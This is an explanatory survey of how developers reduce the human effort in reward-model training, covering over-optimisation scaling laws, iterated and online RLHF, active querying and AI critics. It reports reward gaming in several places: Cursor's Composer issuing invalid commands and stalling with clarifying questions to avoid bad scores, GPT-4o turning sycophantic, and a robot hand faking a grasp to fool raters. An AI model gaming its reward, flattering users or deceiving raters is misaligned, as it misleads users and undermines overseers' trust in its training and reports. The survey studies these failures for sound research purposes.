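Over-optimisation means training an agent against a reward model for so long that its predicted score keeps rising while the quality of its work falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, on its choices between pairs of answers to written instructions. They then optimised language models against these other reward models and tracked the true score.

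They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when the system generated many answers and kept the one with the highest predicted score, and

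$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

under reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it is back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A developer who trains well past the peak can lose the whole benefit of the feedback while the predicted score still shows progress.

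Larger reward models delayed the decline, and so did more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the choices barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the true score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially, so this kind of extra computing could not replace extra judgements. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early, so it did not help either.

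The pattern has appeared in many other settings. *Direct alignment* methods train the agent on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that nearly the same formula describes their decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

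Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the benefit depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two sets the limit, so optimising harder without more comparisons stops helping and may do harm. The square root of the logarithm comes from the problem of picking the best of $N$ drafts. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best one grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ drafts.

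Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again made by a large model instead of people, and it fitted the results closely. The returns diminish very quickly. On their curve, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, or 1.3 million hours of human time even at four seconds each. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and a curve in $\log M$ fitted some of the experiments just as well. On that curve, the same improvement would take 150 million comparisons, or about 170,000 hours, which is still more than almost any developer could pay people to spend on one skill.

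These comparisons were all between answers from the same starting model, so the rule describes what a developer gains by collecting more judgements before training. Judgements collected during training may be more useful, because the developer can focus them on the agent's current mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) suggests that testing a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is an unreliable way to spot a weak one. The researchers trained reward models to compare short stories, some by writing out their reasoning first and others by giving only a verdict. The models that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size tested. But when the researchers used the reward models to train other models to write stories, the ones that gave only a verdict produced better writers in seven of eight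 matched settings.

The ranking of the two types is uncertain because the researchers trained them by different methods, and a model trained on Reddit votes judged the final stories. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. But the broader finding agrees with the experiments on Atari games, where a reward model that worked well for one agent failed when another agent trained on it. Somebody has to check the agent's current behaviour to find out whether the reward model still works.

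### Why people have to keep rating

The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to train in rounds. After each round, people judge the agent's new behaviour, the developer fits the reward model again, and training resumes. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. Splitting a given distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final true score by

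$$\beta d \log k.$$

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. Each further gain of the same size requires doubling the number of rounds, which also doubles the total number of human judgements if every round needs the same number.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 instructions each time. A large reward model was again used in place of human raters. After only one round of comparisons, training for too long drove the true score below its starting level, but with the later reward models the score stayed above that level. For most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

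Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from every round so far gave the best results. Judgements of an earlier version of the agent reveal little about the current version's mistakes, but combining them with new ones still helped, perhaps because they stopped the reward model from forgetting what it had learned. Restarting the agent from its original version each time also helped, because agents that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting wastes some computing, but it avoids wasting human judgements, which cost more.

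Developers can ask for judgements less often as training goes on. Christiano and colleagues made the rate of queries inversely proportional to the number of steps the agent had taken. At that rate, raters answer as many queries between steps 10 million and 20 million as between steps 20 million and 40 million. The total grows slowly, with the logarithm of the training time, but it never stops growing. If the agent's work changes abruptly, as when a market-research agent gains access to a new database, the developer will probably have to raise the rate again.

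More rounds of rating cannot correct the raters' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, without holding it. The people judging the videos were fooled, so a reward model that predicted their judgements perfectly would have rewarded the same trick. The simulated raters in these experiments are never fooled, because their preferences define the true score, so the experiments probably understate the problem.

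### Feedback from ordinary use

A company with many users can collect judgements at almost no cost, without paying raters. Its users judge the work while doing something else, such as when a programmer accepts a suggested edit or a chatbot user clicks a thumbs-up.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, used this kind of feedback to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In an undated post, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned users' reactions into a reward. In a simplified version, a suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, one that the user rejects costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

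$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor didn't need a reward model to generalise from a small number of judgements. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The feedback still went out of date as the model changed, and Cursor took one and a half to two hours to release each version and collect the data for the next step.

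The company later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues; discussed in AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge*, March 2026) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Users kept 2.3% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies than with the earlier version.

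Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor collected feedback. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a bad score. Later, it began asking users clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Cursor got its users' judgements for free, but its staff still had to spend time working out what the agent had learned from them.

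This kind of feedback may also become scarcer as agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users usually reacted within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours at a time and so receive fewer judgements to learn from, though each will cover a complete piece of work.

A well-known failure of easily collected feedback came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

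ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

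A change in weighting can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer, and users' ratings add 0.5. If the ratings count a tenth as much as the primary signal, flattery lowers the total score by 0.25 points, so training discourages it. Weighting the two equally means flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, and training encourages it.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was unlikely to expose their bias. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong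 decision. A few experts' impressions were a better guide here than ratings from many more users.

Easily collected feedback is probably most reliable when users soon find out whether the work was good. Programmers tend to remove code that breaks their program, so an edit that stays in place is some evidence of quality. But someone who gets bad personal advice may feel better for weeks, and a client may give top marks to a market report that confirms an existing plan, then discover the mistake only after signing the contract.

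### What reward models are used for in 2026

Developers now train language models in roughly two ways, as Umer and colleagues describe. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, and reinforcement learning uses that check as the reward. For open-ended work, such as advice or creative writing, developers still train on people's preferences.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, recommends automatic checks wherever a task allows them. A checking program always gives the same answer the same score and costs almost nothing to run, while an agent can find the gaps in a learned reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach. Every task in Mellum 2's reinforcement learning stage had an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers did not need to train a reward model, whose errors might have swamped the useful signal.

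Raters no longer need to check every answer on tasks such as arithmetic and coding, where correctness is often quick to verify. They still have to judge matters such as whether an argument is sound or advice is sensible, which take longer and on which they disagree more. Reward models therefore reduce the number of judgements mainly where each one takes more time.

Reward models can also help a trained agent choose what to do. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers agents that operate a computer and have to repair damage after something goes wrong. The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between possible recovery plans. When the agent needs a plan, a language model proposes several and the reward model picks the one with the highest predicted score, so nobody has to compare them at that point.

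## Choosing which behaviour to ask people about

If a reward model can already predict which of two market reports an analyst will prefer, asking adds little, and the analyst's 20 minutes would be better spent on a different pair. Developers can therefore save human time by choosing queries carefully instead of sampling the agent's work at random. The hard part is estimating how useful an answer will be before getting it.

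### When an answer is worth its cost

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2016, made the price of asking part of the agent's own objective. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also whether to see the reward for it. Seeing the reward costs a fixed amount $c$, called the query cost. Rewards count whether or not the agent sees them, so it tries to maximise

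$$\sum_t (r_t - c\,q_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $q_t$ is 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it doesn't.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments, in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments looks tiny. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but standard algorithms for this kind of problem cannot account for this because they use only the estimated difference between the treatments.

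An answer has value only if it might change what the agent does. More exactly, its value is the expected result of the agent's best decision after hearing it, minus the expected result of its best decision now. The agent should ask when this difference is greater than $c$. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to ask. Krueger and colleagues point out that every game of chess begins from the same position, so a player gains nothing by learning how good that position is. Similarly, if every market report has to start with the same database search, judging that search cannot improve the agent's choices.

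### An example with two options

Suppose an agent has 100 market reports to write, and each acceptable one is worth $500 to the firm. Its usual method produces an acceptable report 70% of the time. A new method has a success rate of either 80% or 20%, with equal probability, so its expected success rate is 50%. An analyst needs 20 minutes to judge whether a report is acceptable, which costs $33.

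Trying the new method once and asking about the result costs $133 on average: $33 for the analyst, and $100 because the report is 20 percentage points less likely to be acceptable. If the report fails, the agent returns to its usual method. If it succeeds, the probability that the new method is good rises to 80%, and its expected success rate to

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

This is still below 70%, so the agent should return to its usual method either way. A single answer is worth nothing.

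Two answers can be worth a lot. After two successes in a row, the probability that the new method is good is 94%, its expected success rate is about 76.5%, and the agent should switch. There is a 34% chance of two successes, so the plan raises the expected success rate on each later report by

$$0.34 \times (0.765 - 0.70) \approx 0.022,$$

which is worth $11. The plan costs about $155, made up of $133 for the first trial and a 50% chance of spending another $43 on the second. It pays for itself if the agent has at least 15 reports left to write after the two trials. With 98 left, the expected gain is about $920.

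If each answer costs $400, the same plan needs 65 later reports to pay for itself, and above about $650 it loses money even with 98. When answers cost enough, the agent should never ask and should rely on what it already believes. The problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning if answers are free, because the agent should then always ask.

For repeated choices among fixed options, Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy is to ask for feedback for a while and then stop for good. If an answer isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it later, because the agent will know no more and will have fewer reports left to use it on. This reasoning assumes that the options stay the same. An agent that is still learning keeps finding new ways to write reports, so raters have to keep answering queries during training.

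### Why nobody computes the value exactly

To find the exact value of an answer, an agent has to consider every sequence of answers it might get and what it would do after each. With $K$ options that either succeed or fail, and $n$ rounds, the number of situations it has to consider grows as $n^{2K}$. For 100 rounds, that is about 100 million with two options and $10^{40}$ with ten. A language model chooses among far more than ten possible reports.

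Looking only one answer ahead takes much less computation, but as the example shows, it makes the agent stop asking too early. One answer rarely changes the agent's choice, so the agent concludes that asking is worthless. Two popular exploration methods also fail. Optimism assumes that uncertain options are as good as they could plausibly be, and Thompson sampling draws a random guess about the rewards from the agent's beliefs. Both then plan as if those rewards were correct, so the agent has no reason to ask about them.

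Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb instead. Let $m$ be the number of answers it would take to change the agent's mind, and $L$ the expected loss from sticking with its current choice for all the remaining rounds. The agent asks if

$$c\,m < \alpha L,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer tunes. In their tests this rule was never quite the best, but it coped better than the alternatives with changes in the query cost.

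In the market report example, $m$ is 2 and $L$ is $25 for each remaining report. With $\alpha = 1$, an agent following the rule would ask whenever at least three reports remain, whereas the plan above needs 17 reports in total to pay for itself. The rule does not account for the chance that the answers will not change the agent's mind. Schulze and Evans found that agents using a version of the rule asked far too often unless it was tuned separately for each kind of problem.

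Schulze and Evans's own method simulates many possible futures before each decision. They tested it on two options with success rates of 20% and 80%, where each answer subtracted half the value of a success from the total reward. A standard planner almost never asked, even with 30 rounds left, because its simulated agents acted more or less at random after getting an answer and so gained nothing from it. Schulze and Evans let the simulated agents learn from the answers, and the improved planner did nearly as well as possible whenever there were more than 15 rounds.

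The improved planner did not scale well. On the largest task tested, with five steps repeated 50 times, it scored 32.9, while an agent that asked about each action the first few times it tried that action scored 42.9.

### Measuring uncertainty by disagreement

Developers of large systems usually choose what to ask people by estimating how uncertain the reward model is, and ignore how much the answer would affect the agent's decisions. A common method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and ask people about the cases where the models' predictions differ most.

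In their experiments with robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the raters' comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent raters the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

Suppose the three models give a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that an analyst will prefer the first of two reports. At least two of them are badly wrong, and the analyst's answer will help to correct them. If all three give 50%, the reports may be equally good, in which case the answer will be close to random. With only one model, an estimate of 50% could come from either case.

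Christiano and colleagues compared choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random, using a program in place of the raters. Choosing by disagreement made the results worse on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and said that ideally they would choose queries by the expected value of the answer. Disagreement among three models gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty. The models may also disagree most about strange clips that the agent will rarely produce again, and answers about those clips do little to improve its behaviour.

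Another way to measure uncertainty is to record which kinds of answer people have already compared. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the language model a bonus for producing answers unlike those in past comparisons. Without this bonus, a model may stop producing a promising style of answer after a few unlucky judgements, and so never get the feedback that would correct the mistake.

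### A tenfold saving with a language model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested how far better-chosen queries can reduce the number of judgements that training needs. Their team at Google DeepMind trained Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. For each prompt, the model produced two answers and the training system received a choice between them. The researchers compared four algorithms:

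1. Offline RLHF collects all the choices on answers from the original model, fits a reward model, and then trains the language model.
2. Periodic RLHF stops after every 25,600 choices, retrains both models from scratch on all the data so far, and collects the next choices on answers from the new language model.
3. Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 choices.
4. Information-directed exploration does the same, but also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to decide which two answers to compare.

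Earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or learning more slowly avoided the problem, but both gave worse final results. Asghari and colleagues solved it with a very small change, which they call an affirmative nudge. In their method, the training signal for an answer is the predicted probability $p$ that it beats the other answer, minus one half. They added a small positive constant $\varepsilon$:

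$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon.$$

If the better answer has a 70% chance of winning, the original signals are +0.2 for it and −0.2 for the other answer. A nudge of 0.05, for example, changes them to +0.25 and −0.15. A plausible reason this helps is that making a bad answer less likely does not determine what replaces it, and the replacement may be worse. The nudge puts more weight on reinforcing answers the model already gives and less on discouraging them.

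To estimate uncertainty, the researchers added 100 small pairs of networks to the reward model. Each pair has one network with fixed random weights and another that learns, and adds their outputs to the main prediction. The learning networks correct for the random ones where there is plenty of data, so the 100 predictions converge there but still differ where data is scarce. All 100 pairs share the large network that reads the text, so they increase the number of parameters by well under 5%, whereas 100 separate reward models would multiply it by 100.

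For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The system requests feedback on the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble. One prompt was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those two would have added almost nothing to the reward model's training.

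Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. The researchers report that earlier work on choosing queries had achieved savings of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. Part of the tenfold saving comes from keeping the feedback up to date rather than from choosing queries, because offline RLHF never collects judgements on the new model's answers. Online RLHF, which compares two of the 16 answers at random, also did much better than the offline method.

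Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving, with 1 million choices matching 1 billion under offline RLHF. They measured the tenfold saving, but they predicted this one by fitting a simple curve to each method's results and assuming both trends continue. For offline RLHF, 1 billion choices is 5,000 times as many as they used, so small errors in the fitted curve would greatly change the predicted saving.

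### What the experiment implies for human time

A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, made the choices in the experiment instead of people. The researchers argue that its preferences are more complex than anything the 9-billion-parameter model can represent, so the results are more likely to carry over to people. This argument is reasonable, because learning from a simple set of rules would have been much easier.

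In other ways the substitute was easier to learn from than people would be. It turned its scores into choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning system also assumed, so its preferences could never be circular. Its judgement did not vary from day to day, and it did not miss errors late in a long answer. The same model also judged the final results. The experiment is good evidence that careful selection can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to learn a complicated but consistent set of preferences. It is weaker evidence about how many comparisons real raters would need to make, and it did not measure how long those comparisons would take.

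If a person took two minutes to compare two answers, 200,000 comparisons would take about 6,700 hours and 20,000 would take about 670 hours. Even if the thousandfold prediction is right, 1 million comparisons would take about 33,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

The method also needs people to answer quickly. The system learns from each batch of 64 choices before selecting the next, and 20,000 choices make about 310 batches. If each choice required an analyst to spend 20 minutes judging market reports, 64 analysts would have to work on each batch at the same time, for more than 100 hours in total. Krueger and colleagues note that keeping people on call is costly. A developer could use larger batches, but the system would then choose more of its queries with out-of-date estimates.

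The researchers also developed all four algorithms by trial and error, which was practical because simulated choices didn't require human raters. Testing 20 variants with real raters, at 20,000 comparisons each, would have taken 400,000 comparisons, twice as many as the offline method used in the main experiment. A developer who can reuse the finished algorithm avoids most of these comparisons, but may have to repeat some of the tuning for a new kind of task.

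### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Another approach is to let a model label the easy cases in a large set and send the rest to people. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, trained a language model on its own prediction when it predicted a clear winner between two answers, and otherwise looked up the label in an existing dataset. This took 32,000 labels instead of 62,000, and the average score on six standard tests was slightly higher, at 59.0 compared with 58.7. The model did worse on three of the tests, including school mathematics.

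Training on the model's confident predictions was important to the method. When Ji and colleagues discarded those predictions, the average score fell to about 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. But a model trained on its own confident mistakes may become more confident in them.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had another AI model, GPT-4o, label every case. They trained a reward model on those labels and ranked the cases by how strongly its scores supported GPT-4o's label. Where the support was strong, the label was usually right. At the very bottom of the ranking, the scores contradicted the labels so strongly that the researchers reversed them without asking anyone. People labelled the cases just above these, where GPT-4o was often wrong but the right answer was unclear.

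The researchers repeated the process several times, retraining the reward model after each round. They counted each human label four times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels wouldn't swamp it. They also left out many of the doubtful cases that nobody had checked. Without these two steps, the human labels made almost no difference.

On a dataset of conversations with a chatbot, GPT-4o alone agreed with the human labels 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the cases, the reward model reached 89.6% agreement. On a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7% of the cases raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. The improvement per human label was 16 times as large on the first dataset, and five times as large on the second, as it was with randomly chosen cases. Language models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than models trained entirely on human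 labels.

The 6–7% figure is probably optimistic, because the human labels in this experiment were unusually clean. The original labels in both datasets contain many mistakes, so Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those it disagreed with, which was 25% in the first dataset and 20% in the second. They treated the corrected labels as the truth. A model trained on the corrected labels performed better, so the reversals probably fixed more errors than they introduced. But they also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, and a developer starting a new project would have no complete set of human labels from which to make such corrections.

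### Reducing human interventions in robot training

When a robot learns a task by trial and error, a person often watches and takes over the controls when it gets stuck. Choosing when to ask for help can save some of this work. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. The arm asked for a correction only when its progress stalled or reversed, and it learned to succeed every time with half as many corrections as an arm that asked constantly. But an arm that asked at random moments did equally well with slightly fewer still. The researchers attribute this to the task being so simple that help is useful at almost any moment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the timing of the corrections mattered.

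*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a computer memory module and folding a towel. The system estimates how close the arm is to finishing. If the estimate stops rising for several steps, the system finds a similar failure in its records of past interventions and steers the arm towards a more promising position that the arm reached later in that attempt. People controlled the arm for 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% under the standard method.

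The success rate also rose, from 81% to 88%, but a difference of seven successes in 100 attempts could be due to chance. The fall in interventions is more convincing because it appeared on all five tasks.

The amount of human time saved is unclear, because Deng and colleagues counted the steps during which a person controlled the robot, not the time spent watching it. In an hour of training, the time at the controls would fall from about 21 minutes to nine. But if somebody still has to watch for when the robot needs help, the session takes an hour of their time with either method.

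*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed live interventions for six tasks, such as plugging in a USB stick and hanging up a spoon. A person demonstrates the task once and marks two points on the path as places to recover from. If the robot strays, the system guides it back towards the path. If it gets stuck near the target, the system returns it to the first point and replays the movement to the second. Once the robot can do the task with little help, the guidance stops so that the robot can find a better way than the one demonstrated.

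The new method needed 154 minutes of training across the six tasks to reach 50 successes in 50 attempts, compared with 237 minutes for the method with live human help, which also began with 20 demonstrations per task. The new method was slower on only one task. People still had to judge whether each attempt succeeded, but it takes only a moment to see whether a plug is in its socket. Liu and colleagues expect the new method to struggle when a task can go wrong in many different ways, because a single demonstration shows too little about how to recover.

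### When the selected cases take longer to judge

Selection reduces the number of queries but not the time each one takes. If a method cuts the number of queries to a fraction $f$ of the original, and each selected query takes $k$ times as long as an average one, the total human time is $f \times k$ times what it was. Ji and colleagues' method uses about half the labels, so it saves no time if the selected cases take twice as long. The tenfold saving in the Gemma experiment disappears if the selected cases take ten times as long, and the saving from labelling 6% of cases disappears if they take about 17 times as long.

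None of these studies reports whether people took longer over selected queries than over random ones. Selection may sometimes save time by removing near-ties, since "Positive" and "Neutral" are easier to tell apart than two phrasings of the same answer. It could also add time. In another example from Asghari and colleagues, the selected answers gave different explanations for a 1933 order about gold, and a careful rater would have to read the article to choose between them.

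Cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. Xu and colleagues found mistaken human labels among the cases their method would send to people. A developer may need several raters for each hard case, which multiplies the rating time. For example, 10,000 random comparisons of market reports at 20 minutes each take about 3,300 hours. If selection cuts the number to 1,000, but each comparison needs three raters who take 40 minutes apiece, the total is 2,000 hours, so a tenfold cut in comparisons saves only 40% of the time.

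Choosing cases by uncertainty also misses the reward model's confident mistakes. Models trained on the same judgements may all overrate a report with polished prose and a false premise, and then the report won't be sent to a person to judge. The usual protection is to have people judge some of the confident cases too. Xu and colleagues did this with fewer than 0.1% of the cases, which is at most 161 of the 161,000 in the chatbot dataset. A sample of that size would reveal widespread mislabelling by GPT-4o, but if only one confident case in 200 were mislabelled, there would be about a 45% chance of finding no errors.

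## Using AI and automatic tests to help with judging

The other way to save human time is to make each judgement quicker. An analyst who needs 20 minutes to judge a market report could finish sooner if a program had already checked the prices against their sources, or if a model had flagged errors in the forecast. With some of these aids a person still decides the verdict, while with others a model or program decides it and people only write the instructions or the test.

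### Agents that help people judge other agents

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for work that people cannot judge unaided. The developer first trains an agent $A_1$ on a task simple enough for people to judge. $A_1$ then helps people judge the work of a second agent, $A_2$, on a harder task, $A_2$ helps them judge $A_3$, and so on. An agent can help, for example, by summarising a large amount of data or solving a small problem that the user has separated from the main task.

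To help people judge a fantasy novel written by an agent, helper AIs might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. These tasks are all easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge whether a plot summary was accurate. For a market report, one helper could set each price beside the passage it came from, and another could list the forecast's assumptions. People still have to judge the helpers' work while training them, and then combine their output into a verdict on the report.

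The method works only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge, and if the helpers together cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a report mentions the risks to its forecast, the agent may drop the risks to make room for something that earns a better score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for anything the first one missed.

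They compare the method to a hierarchy of problems in logic. Without a helper, the agent proposes an output $x$ and the user checks whether it is good, written $\varphi(x)$. With one helper, the problem becomes more like

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y),$$

which means that there is some $x$ for which $\varphi$ holds whatever $y$ is. For example, $x$ could be a market report and $y$ an objection that the helper raises. A good report survives every objection, but the user only has to judge the objection in front of them. Each further level of help adds another "for all" or "there exists", and a finite number of these is enough to write almost any statement that mathematicians care about. The method could therefore apply to very hard questions in principle. But the analogy assumes that the helper always finds the strongest objection and that the user never misjudges it.

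Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let $e_k$ be the share of wrong judgements when training agent $A_k$, $b$ the share that people would get wrong even with a perfect helper, and $a$ the number of extra errors that each error at one level causes at the next:

$$e_k = b + a\,e_{k-1}.$$

If people get 2% of judgements wrong at the first level and $b$ is also 2%, the error rate stays below 4% when $a = 0.5$. When $a = 1.5$, it reaches 16% at the fourth level and 26% at the fifth. Leike and colleagues hoped to keep errors from growing by using several helpers at once or by training agents to look for each other's mistakes.

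### Judging a book summary without reading the book

In an early test of the idea, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarise whole books. The books were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words, and a rater needed more than 12 hours to read one.

The researchers split each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. They then joined about ten of these summaries for the model to summarise, and repeated the process until one summary covered the whole book. Raters compared pairs of summaries at every level, but judged each pair only against the text it summarised. At the lowest level this was a passage from the book, and at higher levels it was a set of shorter summaries.

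Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another 1.5. Raters usually made three comparisons per passage, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time people spent on the roughly 100,000 comparisons and written summaries would have been enough for at most 2,000 books if they had read each one in full.

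Testing the result still required people to read whole books. Two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and scored the model's. At 12 hours per book, the reading comes to 960 hours. The best model's summaries were much worse than the human ones on average, although about 5% of them scored six out of seven, as some human summaries did.

Errors did accumulate in this experiment. Summaries of whole books scored much lower than summaries at any single level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance, but a rater who saw only the passage would have had trouble noticing the mistake. Raters also agreed less when the lower-level summaries were incoherent, so the feedback got worse at higher levels. Training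 on every level did no better than training on only the lowest two, and the last model Wu and colleagues trained this way did worse than the one before, for reasons they could not explain.

GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so the researchers had to split the books for the model as well as the raters. Current models can read an entire novel at once, but a person still takes 12 hours to read one. Splitting the work also lets a person trace a doubtful claim in the final summary down through the levels to the original passage.

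### AI critics for code

A helper can also look for mistakes directly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. Given a question and an answer, CriticGPT writes a critique that quotes parts of the answer and describes what is wrong with each.

Training a critic requires code with known mistakes. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing critic would miss at least one time in three. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier than ranking critiques of ordinary code because they knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

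Contractors also reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, yet CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and it did so much more often than people. McAleese and colleagues could control how many problems it reported by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

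$$\text{predicted rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but contain more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques deleted many of its comments and occasionally added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer false alarms, but more than critiques that people wrote alone.

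The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic found a problem, a second rater looked at the answer and the critique together. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed there was a problem and lowered the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. A rater would therefore have to reread about 17 of these answers to find a bad one unaided, but only about four that the critic had flagged. Some of the difference could come from raters believing false criticisms.

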